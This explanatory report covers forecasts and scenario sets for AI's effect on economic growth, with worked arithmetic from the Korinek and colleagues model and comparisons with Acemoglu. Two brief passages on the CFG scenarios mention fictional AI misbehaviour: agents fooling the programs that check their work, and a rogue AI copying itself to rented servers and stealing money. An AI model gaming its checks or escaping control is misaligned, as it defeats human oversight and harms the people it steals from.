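# Planning for fast and slow AI-driven economic growth: scenarios for governance and forecasting

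## Growth rates and why AI planners care about them

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services a country produces. In rich countries it is usually slow. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect the US economy to grow about 2.0 percent a year over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI-company employees, policy researchers, practised forecasters and the public. AI may change that pace, but economists disagree about how much. Published estimates run from a few hundredths of a percentage point of extra growth a year to unprecedented rates. AI planners need a view of where in that range the effect is likely to fall, because a policy that suits one end can be useless at the other.

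### What a growth figure measures

The standard measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP). The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US figures, defines it in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* as the value of final goods and services produced within the country. "Final" excludes what firms use up in production, so the flour in a loaf of bread counts once, in the price of the loaf. GDP equals consumer spending plus private investment, government spending and net exports. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes, and economists nearly always mean real GDP when they talk about growth.

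Investment counts towards GDP, so building a data centre raises GDP whether or not the AI it runs ever makes anyone more productive. Some of the recent growth has come this way. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD, a group of 38 industrialised countries, credits the boom in AI investment with boosting world growth. GDP also misses most of the benefit when someone uses a chatbot to plan a holiday or sort out a dispute with a landlord.

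US statisticians quote quarterly growth as an annual rate, as if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. The 4.3 percent reported for the third quarter of 2026 therefore means that output rose about 1.1 percent in those three months, as The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) explains. The first estimate for that quarter was 3.4 percent, and much of the revision came from new data on software prices. Since early 2025 the quarterly rate has ranged from 0.1 to 4.3 percent, according to the chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively, an effect too small to pick out from a single quarter.

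The starting point is a US economy that grew 2.1 percent in 2025, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026). It grew at annual rates of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026) reports that the OECD expects 2.4 percent growth in 2027. Big Wall Street firms expect 1.9 to 2.5 percent that year, with a recession possible if AI spending collapses, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026).

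### Productivity, and who receives the income

Output can grow because people work more, because they have more capital (machines, buildings, software, computing power), or because the same labour and capital produce more than before. Economists call the last of these growth in total factor productivity (TFP), and they calculate it by subtracting growth in the combined input of capital and labour from growth in output. In the US private nonfarm business sector in 2025, output rose 2.6 percent and combined input rose 1.7 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) puts TFP growth at 0.8 percent, which differs from 0.9 because of rounding.

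Combining the growth of capital and labour inputs into one number requires weighting each by its share of income. About 60 cents of each dollar the US economy produces goes to workers (the labour share) and 40 cents to owners of capital (the capital share), according to the rounded figures in *What will our economic future look like?*, the AI developer Anthropic's guide to its own economic model. In 2025 capital input grew 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent, so combined input grew about 1.7 percent (0.4 × 2.7 + 0.6 × 1.1).

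The same arithmetic can break down ordinary growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's guide, assumes that without AI the US economy would grow 2 percent a year. Its settings imply that about 1 percentage point of this comes from TFP, 0.8 from extra capital and 0.2 from a larger labour force.

TFP and GDP can give very different impressions of the same future. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, AI raises TFP by only about 3 percent by 2030 but raises GDP by 8.3 percent, because firms also install much more capital. Comparing two estimates therefore requires checking that they are of the same quantity.

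How GDP is divided matters as much as how large it is. In the most extreme scenario of the same paper, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but the labour share falls from 60 to about 45 percent. Workers as a group would then receive about 59 percent of no-AI GDP (1.32 × 45), almost the same as the 60 percent they would have received without AI.

### Compounding

Growth compounds, so an economy that grows at a rate *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting size after *t* years. Over time, small differences in *g* become large differences in size. At moderate rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives roughly the number of years the economy takes to double.

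| Growth per year | Size after 5 years | Size after 10 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.10 | 1.22 | 35 |
| 5% | 1.28 | 1.63 | 14 |
| 15% | 2.01 | 4.05 | 5 |
| 30% | 3.71 | 13.8 | 2.6 |

For an advanced economy, slow growth means about 2.5 percent a year or less, and moderate growth means between about 2.5 and 10 percent. Fast growth is more than 10 percent a year sustained for several years, and its upper end, at roughly 30 percent or more, is called explosive growth. The US economy in 2026 is near the line between slow and moderate growth.

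Anthropic gives a doubling time of 4.5 years for 15 percent growth, while the table gives 5. Most of the difference comes from compounding, since compounding continuously instead of once a year gives a doubling time of about 4.6 years. A more serious problem is that the doubling time assumes growth stays at 15 percent for years. The model of Korinek and colleagues ends in 2030, just as growth reaches that rate, so it doesn't show whether the rate would last.

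### A higher level or a faster rate

Many disagreements about AI and growth are about whether AI will raise output once or raise the growth rate permanently. Suppose AI raises output by 10 percent over five years and then has no further effect. Growth runs at about 4 percent for those five years instead of 2, then returns to 2, and the economy stays 10 percent larger than it would have been. If AI instead raises the growth rate permanently from 2 to 2.5 percent, the gain is only about 2.5 percent after five years, but it passes 10 percent after roughly twenty years and reaches about 28 percent after fifty.

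In the first few years, an observer could easily mistake a one-off gain for the start of a boom and a lasting gain for noise.

Studies also report their results in different units, which hides how far apart the results are. Karger and colleagues set a University of Pennsylvania projection that AI makes GDP 1.5 percent larger by 2035 beside an OECD estimate that AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in highly exposed countries. Compounded over the decade, the OECD's figures come to a productivity gain of roughly 4 to 14 percent. Converting a level gain into years of ordinary growth also helps. At 2 percent growth a year, the 8.3 percent gain in the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues equals about four years of growth, and the 32 percent gain in their extreme scenario equals about fourteen.

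Research is the usual candidate for turning a one-off gain from AI into a lasting one. If AI only makes existing work cheaper, the gains stop once it has spread to all the work it can do. If it also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, the gains might continue. But Korinek and colleagues use a standard type of growth model in which new ideas get harder to find as the stock of them grows, so a single increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate. The short-run effect is also small. In their model, a 5 percent gain in GDP brings a 5 percent larger research budget, which lifts TFP growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. They note that the model omits some important feedback between research and automation and that its innovation effects are probably a lower bound.

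### Capability, diffusion and economic effect

"How fast will AI go?" combines questions that have separate answers. Capability is what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Diffusion is how widely people use AI for the work it can do. The effect on the economy depends on both, as well as on how much each use saves and whether other parts of the economy can keep up. Karger and colleagues also criticize the public debate for combining these questions, but they divide them slightly differently, asking about capability, then economic effects (including diffusion), then policy.

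Korinek and colleagues estimate how much of the economy's work AI does by multiplying capability, the share of tasks that AI affects, by diffusion, the share of occasions on which people use AI for those tasks. For mid-2026 they put capability at 14 percent and diffusion at 10 percent, so AI does about 1.4 percent of the work. Both inputs are rough. The 14 percent comes from usage records of Anthropic's model, Claude, and the 10 percent is a judgement that starts from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. The calculation is still useful for comparing the two. If capability stopped improving today and diffusion rose to 100 percent, AI's share of the work would rise to 14 percent. If AI came to affect half of all tasks and diffusion stayed at 10 percent, the share would reach only 5 percent.

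So AI capability can improve quickly while economic growth barely moves. AI use is still limited. The OECD's chief economist says in The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026) that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI for work every day, and that most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their work around it. Growth can also outpace capability for a while if firms make fuller use of existing systems.

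Scenario labels add to the confusion. In the "rapid" scenario of Karger and colleagues, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. "Rapid" describes only capability, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or trouble with integration could delay real-world use. Under that scenario, the experts expect moderate GDP growth of around 4 percent a year. An economist and an engineer may therefore agree completely about what AI will be able to do and still expect different rates of growth.

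### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability, and events can prove it wrong. A scenario is a detailed possible future that planners use to test their plans, and it doesn't need a probability. Korinek and colleagues say their scenarios "are not predictions" and assign them no probabilities. The scenarios let readers compare assumptions by showing what would follow for output, wages and jobs if AI affected a given number of tasks and people used it to a given extent.

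A conditional forecast falls between the two, because it predicts what would happen if a given scenario came about. Karger and colleagues collected both conditional and unconditional forecasts. Taking everything into account, the median respondent in every group expects growth of 2.5 percent a year around 2030. The 4 percent above is conditional on rapid AI progress, so it would be a mistake to quote it as what experts expect.

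In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek argues for using scenarios because the course and timing of AI progress are so uncertain. He and Donghyun Suh compared a business-as-usual path with paths on which transformative AI arrives in 5 or 20 years. When nobody can defend a single forecast, working through several futures at least shows which decisions depend on the answer. But readers supply the missing probabilities themselves and tend to treat the middle scenario as the likely one. Some economists who reviewed Anthropic's model thought its extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others felt that its modest one understated what the data already show.

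### Why the growth rate matters to governance

Faster growth enlarges the tax base, and the US government starts with a deficit that the OECD expects to reach 7.4 percent of GDP in 2026, according to ABC Color's *La ODCE proyecta que la economía de Estados Unidos crecerá por encima* (2026). Revenue rises less than growth would suggest if income shifts from wages, which most tax systems tax heavily, to capital, which they often tax lightly. Unemployment also depends on the pace of growth. In 2030 it is barely changed in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues but reaches nearly 12 percent in their extreme one, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports. Faster growth also gives institutions less time to adapt. If a tax reform or retraining scheme takes five years from proposal to operation, the economy grows by 10 percent in that time at an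 annual rate of 2 percent, and doubles at 15 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that slow and uneven diffusion may call for targeted help to displaced workers, while rapid and broad automation may require changes to taxation and redistribution on a scale without peacetime precedent.

Growth also affects how willing governments are to restrain AI. Bloomberg's summary of the Wall Street outlooks for 2027, carried by The Business Times, concludes that the outlook "ultimately hinges on AI", and JPMorgan's economists compare the economy to an aircraft flying on one engine. If a government limited AI development in that situation, the economic losses would be quick and visible, whereas the harm it hoped to prevent might be years away or never come. Very fast growth would make those losses larger, but it might also cause enough disruption that voters demand limits, and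 it is hard to know in advance which pressure would be stronger. Slow growth does not make restraint easy either, since a country with little other growth has more reason to protect the AI boom.

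## How scenario sets are built, and four ways growth can be slow

Scenario writers must choose how the futures differ, how many to include, how far ahead to look, whether to tell them as stories or compute them, and whether to attach probabilities. These choices matter because a planner can't test a policy against a kind of slow growth that the set leaves out.

Five sets illustrate the choices. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, used the three paths he had modelled with Suh: business as usual; a "baseline" on which artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) arrives within 20 years; and an aggressive path on which it arrives within five. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives civil servants five futures, from "Slow Burn"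 to "Take-Off". *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five stories with two endings each. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics has a central case and three alternatives named Breakthrough, Disruption and Disappointment. The firm gives the long-run results in *The economic impact of AI*, and Santaniello and Moroz (2026) explain the method in *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*.

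| Set | What varies | Horizon | Growth | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek | Whether and when AGI arrives | AGI in 5 or 20 years, or not at all | Past trend in business as usual; much faster with AGI, but no rate given | Frictions that would slow the rollout of AGI |
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access to models, security, adoption, job displacement, global cooperation | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Mostly in words, from "minimal" uplift to the rates of the post-war boom | UK policy responses; likelihoods |
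| CFG | Speed of AI progress; whether one actor dominates | 2029 to 2032 | One extra point of US growth in one ending; 4–5 percent in rich countries in another | Likelihoods; effects sector by sector |
| Sytsma | Whether AI can replace workers and researchers | 2045 | 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 in Tool World, 5.8 in Agent World | Safety failures, unemployment, trade, energy limits |
| Oxford Economics | Tasks AI can do, tasks firms give it, effect on jobs | 2060 | World growth in the 2030s: 2.4 percent (central), almost 3, 2.8 and 2.2 | Any case of fast growth |

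The rates in the growth column cover different economies. Oxford Economics gives rates for the world, Sytsma for a single advanced economy, and the Government Office for Science mainly for the UK.

### Variables and the number of scenarios

The simplest scenario sets vary one thing. Korinek varies the arrival of AGI, and Sytsma varies whether AI can stand in for people. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) varies AI progress, and treats stalling, slowing, continuing and accelerating progress as all plausible. Such sets are easy to remember, but they make everything else depend on one variable. In Korinek's set, AGI always brings much faster growth, so planners who use it won't consider a world with AGI and slow growth.

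Santaniello and Moroz use three variables, which they call levers: how many tasks generative AI could automate, how many of those tasks firms will automate, and whether automation helps workers or replaces them. Because of the third variable, two of their scenarios have similar productivity gains but very different unemployment. The Government Office for Science made a related correction to its scenarios. Its 2023 set included job losses under adoption, but its 2026 set treats them as a separate variable, since people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it.

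CFG's team began with 25 parameters and kept nine, preferring those most causally independent of each other. It dropped "quick AI uptake" and "job loss" because they mostly follow from other parameters, and "global economic crisis" because it mostly acts through them. These cuts make sense for a set about who controls AI, but they would be a serious loss in a set about growth, because adoption and investment then enter only as background to the stories. *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, a set for the G7 countries, distinguishes flat AI, US-led AI, multipolar AI and AGI, so it mixes who leads with how capable AI becomes.

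With several variables, the number of combinations grows quickly. The 2023 British set had five uncertainties with two extremes each, or 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other, eliminated incoherent combinations, leaving 13, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters allow 512 combinations. Its team ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that didn't fit together, then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories.

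Some combinations were dropped for reasons other than plausibility. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse. It says it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the alternative is unlikely. A future's absence from a scenario set is therefore weak evidence that it won't happen.

### How far ahead to look

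A short horizon can hide most of the difference between two growth paths. In most of Sytsma's simulations, the Agent World economy takes 10 to 15 years to start pulling away from the Tool World economy, so a planner who compared them only to 2030 would conclude that the choice between them hardly matters. The Government Office for Science addresses this by giving each scenario an outlook to 2040. The outlook for its Slow Burn scenario includes faster growth if firms overcome the obstacles to adoption.

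Oxford Economics says GDP in the G7 countries could be 8 percent higher by 2060 in its Breakthrough scenario. Spread over 34 years, that is a little over 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. But Santaniello and Moroz expect the boost to be largest while adoption is spreading and to fade afterwards, leaving a one-off gain in the level of output. The average therefore understates the change firms and workers would see in the 2030s.

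### Stories and simulations

Stories can include things that economic models handle badly, such as a diplomatic crisis or a public backlash, but they are much worse at growth rates. The British scenario "Augmented Growth" describes an "economic boom" in which, according to the Government Office for Science, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s. That is about 2.9 percent a year, just above the line between slow and moderate growth. CFG's growth figures are also part of the narrative. It made separate projections for the computing power of the largest training runs and for the automation of AI research, but not for GDP.

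Sytsma computes growth from a model in which new ideas raise productivity and research effort, *R*, produces the ideas. In simplified notation, with *H* human researchers:

- Tool World: *R* = (1 + *a*)*H*
- Agent World: *R* = *H* + *bN*

Here *a* is the boost that AI tools give each human researcher, *N* is the number of AI researchers, and *b* is how productive each AI researcher is compared with a person. Sytsma lets *a* range from 0.1 to 0.9, so tools can at most nearly double research effort, and after that the human population limits it. *N* grows with spending on computing power and with falling hardware prices, so it can far exceed the number of people. In Agent World, AI workers also substitute for people in ordinary production by adding to the labour force.

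He ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs from wide ranges. Agent World grew by 5.8 percent a year on average, but the median was 4.6 percent because a few explosive runs pulled up the average. Those runs also inflate the headline result that Agent World's economy is 3.55 times the size of Tool World's by 2045. If Agent World grew at its median rate of 4.6 percent and Tool World at its median of 2.0 percent, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times the size of Tool World's.

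The most important input is the number of AI workers that a unit of computing power can support. Sytsma's range for it spans a factor of 1,000, and he classes it as "highly speculative". So the spread of results mainly reflects his assumptions, and running the simulation doesn't make those assumptions more certain. A simulation still has an advantage over a story, because anyone who disputes an input can change it and see how much the results change.

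### Whether to attach probabilities

Korinek wrote in 2023 that each of his three scenarios had a greater than 10 percent chance. If the three cover every possibility, each could still be anywhere between 10 and 80 percent, so planners can mainly conclude that they shouldn't ignore any of them. The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods out of its scope because, in its view, calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it.

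A more technical reason for leaving out probabilities is that the British scenarios overlap and the world could move from one to another, so their probabilities wouldn't need to add up to 100 percent. Forecasters would first have to redraw the scenarios as mutually exclusive alternatives. Sytsma's simulations don't supply probabilities either. Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World in about 2 percent of runs, but that is a 2 percent chance only if his input ranges reflect how likely each value really is.

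Scenarios without probabilities are harder to use for planning. A finance ministry deciding how much to spend on preparing for mass unemployment needs some idea of how likely it is. Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters for the odds of three capability scenarios.

### Four routes to slow growth

**AI stops improving much.** In CFG's "Plateau", developers run out of high-quality training data, and AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work. A fictional company bets on one very large training run in 2027. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary and useful tool. CFG finished the story in April 2025, and the story's timing already looks wrong. In the story, capabilities level off during 2026, but the Government Office for Science cites a measurement by the evaluation group METR showing that by February 2026 the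 best models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time.

AI progress could still stall later. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, and even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than today's. Planners in this scenario have time, since job losses are mostly among junior staff, but they may be unprepared if a breakthrough follows. Outcomes can also differ widely after a stall. Open Frontier has the same capability score as Slow Burn, but cheap open-weight models spread further through the economy, so both productivity gains and cyberattacks are larger.

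**AI is capable but spreads slowly or meets bottlenecks.** Korinek lists regulation, organisational friction, chip shortages and society's wish to keep people as judges, priests or lawmakers among the things that could hold back even AGI. In Oxford Economics' Disappointment pathway, adoption is slower, stops at a lower level and brings smaller gains, so world growth in the 2030s is about 2.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent in the central case.

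The British set has no scenario with high capability and low adoption, although the Government Office for Science acknowledges that the two could coexist. On its five-point scales, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The omission matters because growth in such a scenario would be low, yet criminals could already use the capable systems, and growth might rise quickly if the obstacles to adoption were removed. Governments can change many of those obstacles, such as grid connections and liability law.

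Slow growth is possible even after capable AI has spread widely. In "Transformation Economy", firms replace large numbers of office workers from 2029, and only half of them find new jobs. Unemployment and lower wages reduce consumer spending, which cancels almost all of the growth that advanced AI was expected to add, and profits that go abroad reduce UK growth further. Santaniello and Moroz model a similar shock in Disruption and get a much smaller loss. World growth is 2.8 percent instead of almost 3, so unemployment removes about a third of the extra growth from AI. The results may differ partly because profits that leave Britain still count in world GDP. The British result also depends on the government doing nothing, which the exercise requires, though a real government would probably respond.

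**Governments or companies hold AI back.** Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI is developed or deployed. In CFG's "Diplomacy", a rogue AI system copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000. The US and China later agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, although both continue development in private. In the ending "Unstable pause", systems that can do the work of specialist scientists sit mostly unused by 2031, and a company's chief executive urges the US president to let the economy benefit from them. The president allows a limited trial, and China follows within days.

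Pacing puts planners under pressure that a stall doesn't, because everyone can see the growth they are giving up. But pacing doesn't have to keep growth slow for long. In the other ending, "Licensed utopia", safety research succeeds, a treaty lets licensed companies proceed, and growth in developed countries reaches 4 to 5 percent.

Sytsma defines Tool World as one where AI is "never allowed (or never able)" to replace people fully. The two cases have the same GDP but very different policy implications. If AI can't fully replace people, keeping it as a tool sacrifices no GDP. If it can, he estimates that giving up Agent World until 2045 is worthwhile only if the safety and other benefits are worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. That estimate assumes the autonomous systems would have been safe.

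**Investment collapses.** In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 reduces credit and business investment, many start-ups fail, and UK growth slows for a while without a recession. A correction can also happen when the technology is useful. In Open Frontier, it happens because cheap open-weight models are good enough for most businesses, so the leading developers lose much of their value while more people can afford the technology.

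Santaniello and Moroz describe how such a shock spreads. Firms that overinvested cut their spending, share prices fall, and households that feel poorer buy less. AI spending has supported US business investment for two years, so growth would lose that support well before anyone knew how productive the technology was. Planners would have to act within months, whereas the other routes to slow growth develop over years.

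The effect of subsidising AI adoption by small firms depends on why growth is slow. If capabilities have stalled, the subsidy brings modest gains from mature tools. If AI is capable but spreading slowly, the subsidy addresses the problem directly. Under pacing, it can only promote systems that the rules permit, and it may strengthen the lobby for looser rules. After a collapse in investment, firms may be too short of credit to use it. An economy growing at 2 percent could be in any of the first three situations, and a government couldn't tell which from GDP figures alone.

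The Slow Burn scenario combines weaker AI progress, restricted adoption and a market correction. If a policy fails in that scenario, the planner can't tell which of the three caused the failure. A scenario set meant for economic policy needs several slow scenarios that change one cause at a time, even though the real causes would probably occur together.

### Objections to scenario sets

Labels encourage readers to assume the middle scenario is the most likely one. "Baseline" means AGI within 20 years in Korinek's set, an economy without AI in Sytsma's, and the firm's central forecast in Oxford Economics'. Many readers will assume the last meaning.

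One remedy is to leave out the middle scenario. Sytsma models only two extremes, but he says that growth could lie between them, so a reader is likely to assume a point near the middle. The Government Office for Science does better by putting two scenarios on its middle path for AI progress, one with a boom and one in which weak consumer demand cancels almost all of AI's expected boost to growth. A reader who assumes moderate progress must still ask what else would have to happen. Stating probabilities would address the problem more directly, if the scenario writers can defend them. Without probabilities, the best protection is probably for planners to test their policies on the outer scenarios first.

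Scenario sets may also reflect the interests of whoever pays for them. Oxford Economics sells subscribers access to its model, and it gains if clients feel uncertain about AI. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on AI risk, helped fund Sytsma's report for RAND, though RAND says its donors have no influence on its findings. Anthropic, which sells AI, published the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. CFG kept people with direct industry ties out of its expert group, but the experts may still have shared a view of where AI is heading. They included members of the AI Futures Project, which produced the fast-moving *AI 2027* scenario.

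A report's result can't be predicted from its sponsor, though. In Sytsma's report, advocates of autonomous AI can find a far larger economy, and sceptics a fairly small loss from doing without it. Oxford Economics' central forecast is that AI will make the US economy about 3.5 percent more productive over the next decade, which is at the cautious end of published estimates.

The larger risk is that a sponsor's interests shape what the scenarios include. A British government team naturally worries about profits leaving Britain, and its rule against modelling UK policy keeps the government's own mistakes out of the scenarios. The rule usefully lets departments test their own proposals, and the team states it openly. CFG also publishes the parameters it discarded, so a critic can put one back. A planner can likewise add to the British set a scenario in which AI is highly capable but few firms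 use it.

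## From assumptions about AI to a growth rate by 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a fairly simple model to turn scenarios into growth rates. A patient reader can work through the middle scenario by hand and get within a percentage point of the published GDP figure.

### The inputs

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. In Anthropic's example of a nurse, AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, and it may order the ward's supplies on its own. It may also create work, such as checking how well an AI system triages patients. Each task consists of many instances, or single performances of the task, so some nurses can use AI for discharge instructions while others write them without it.

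Five inputs describe AI:

- Affected share (*m*): the share of all the work people do, weighted by pay, that AI affects.
- Diffusion (*d*): the share of instances of that work for which people actually use AI.
- Gain per task (*a*): how far AI lowers the cost of each instance. It is a logarithm, so 0.45 means that the cost falls by 36 percent and the same spending buys 57 percent more.
- Automated share (*ψ*): the share of those instances that AI does outright. A worker using AI does the rest.
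- New tasks (*ρ*): the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI takes over.

In the model, AI directly affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62 percent of US workers. It affects other workers indirectly.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share, *m* | 20% | 30% | 50% |
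| Diffusion, *d* | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI, *m* × *d* | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per task, *a* | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automated share, *ψ* | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task, *ρ* | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 reading, in which AI did about 1.4 percent of the work, and assume that this share reaches 4, 12 or 30 percent in three and a half years. The 2030 values are assumptions, though most have some basis in data. The affected shares range from the low end to near the high end of published ratings of what language models could feasibly do. The automated share starts from records of how people use Claude, in which about half of use in the chat application and about three quarters of use through the programming interface looks like automation. In the US, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987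 but ran at about half their number from 1987 to 2017, so the modest scenario continues the recent pattern, while the extreme one departs from it.

The gain per task is harder to estimate. Korinek and colleagues take their starting values of 0.30 to 0.45 from field trials and from firms at the frontier, including a study of Anthropic's staff. An estimate based on conversations with Claude is 1.6, roughly four times as large. The lower figures are probably closer to what a typical firm gains after accounting for the work of checking and fixing the output.

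### From cheaper tasks to higher productivity

Hulten's theorem connects these inputs to TFP. If an activity gets cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the percentage fall in its cost times its share of total spending. For example, if trucking accounts for 10 percent of spending and becomes 5 percent cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.5 percent.

Now take one dollar of spending in the substantial scenario. About 60 cents of it pays for work that people do. AI affects 30 percent of that work, or 18 cents' worth. People use AI for 40 percent of the instances, which leaves 7.2 cents. The cost of that part falls by 0.45, which saves about 3.2 cents. In symbols, with *s* for the labour share:

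TFP gain ≈ *s* × *m* × *d* × *a* = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

TFP is therefore about 3 percent higher than it would be without AI. The exact solution is 0.029, and the 3.1 percent that Korinek and colleagues report also includes a small contribution from faster research. The shortcut becomes less accurate as the changes get larger. For the extreme scenario it gives 0.144, or about 15 percent, whereas the full model gives 13.4 percent. As AI makes tasks cheaper, they take up a smaller share of total spending, so further savings on them raise TFP by less.

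Because the inputs multiply, moderate disagreements about each one become a large disagreement about the total. The extreme scenario's gain is twenty times the modest one's, although no single input is more than three times as large. The formula also treats capability and diffusion as interchangeable. The TFP gain is the same if AI could affect 60 percent of work and people use it for a fifth of that work as it is if AI could affect 20 percent and people use it for three fifths. Economists couldn't tell the two cases apart from productivity data alone, even though AI is far more capable in the first.

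The automated share and new tasks don't appear in the formula. A cost saving raises productivity by the same amount whether it comes from a worker with an AI tool or from AI working alone. Those two inputs matter for investment and jobs.

### The same arithmetic with a much lower answer

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the same theorem and finds that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. He starts from an estimate that AI could help with or take over about 20 percent of work, and assumes that firms will find this worthwhile for about 23 percent of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saves about 27 percent of labour costs on a task. Since labour is only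 part of the cost, he uses an overall saving of 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent.

The TFP gain in the substantial scenario is about five times as large as in Acemoglu's calculation. AI does 12 percent of the work in the scenario and 4.6 percent in his calculation, which accounts for a factor of 2.6. Most of the rest comes from the gain per task, which is 0.45 in the scenario. Acemoglu's figure is 27 percent, or about 0.3 on the same logarithmic scale.

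Acemoglu's inputs are very close to those of the modest scenario, where AI does 4 percent of the work with a gain of 0.30 and TFP rises by 0.7 percent. The main difference is that the modest scenario gets there by 2030, while he allows ten years. So a sceptic like Acemoglu and someone who expects the substantial scenario disagree mostly about how much work firms will find worth giving to AI, and how soon.

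The mid-2026 data don't contradict his 4.6 percent, since AI's share of work would still have to triple to reach it. His figure for savings per task is more outdated, because it comes from experiments on much weaker systems than people use now. He would reply that early experiments picked tasks that AI learns easily, and after adjusting for harder tasks he lowers his estimate to below 0.53 percent. His method also counts only savings on existing kinds of work, so gains from a new drug or a new industry would add to his estimate.

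Despite his low estimate, Acemoglu was one of more than 200 economists, executives and researchers who signed an open letter in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). The signatories urged policymakers to prioritise research on AI's economic effects and to build guardrails before a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

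### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

In the substantial scenario, GDP gains more than TFP, mostly because of investment. A more productive economy supports more capital of every kind, and automation requires machines, largely computing power, to do the work employees did before.

The amount of extra capital that firms want, if capital costs no more than it does now, is approximately:

extra capital wanted ≈ *mda* + *ψmd* × [(1 − *ρ*) − (1 − *σ*)*a*] / 0.4

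The first term is the extra capital that goes with higher productivity, and the second is the capital that automation needs. The 0.4 is capital's share of income. The new symbol, *σ*, measures how readily buyers switch towards work that gets cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set it to 0.5, so a 10 percent fall in the price of a task raises the amount people buy by only about 5 percent, and total spending on the task falls. With the substantial scenario's inputs:

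0.054 + 0.09 × (0.75 − 0.225) / 0.4 = 0.054 + 0.118 = 0.172

Firms would therefore like about 17 percent more capital, and automation accounts for more than two thirds of the increase. They get less than that because savers and lenders supply more only for a higher return. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the rental rate, which is what firms pay each year to use capital. Each 1 percent rise also reduces the amount firms want by about 0.83 percent. Supply and demand balance when the rental rate has risen by 0.172 / (3 + 0.83) = 0.045, which increases the capital stock by 3 × 0.045 = 0.135.

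The last step is ordinary growth accounting, in which extra capital counts in proportion to capital's share of income:

GDP gain ≈ 0.032 + 0.4 × 0.135 = 0.086

That is about 9 percent. The full model, which avoids the shortcuts and subtracts the output lost to higher unemployment, gives 8.3 percent. Capital contributes 0.054 of the 0.086, so well over half of the extra GDP comes from investment rather than from productivity itself.

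| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP above the no-AI path | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
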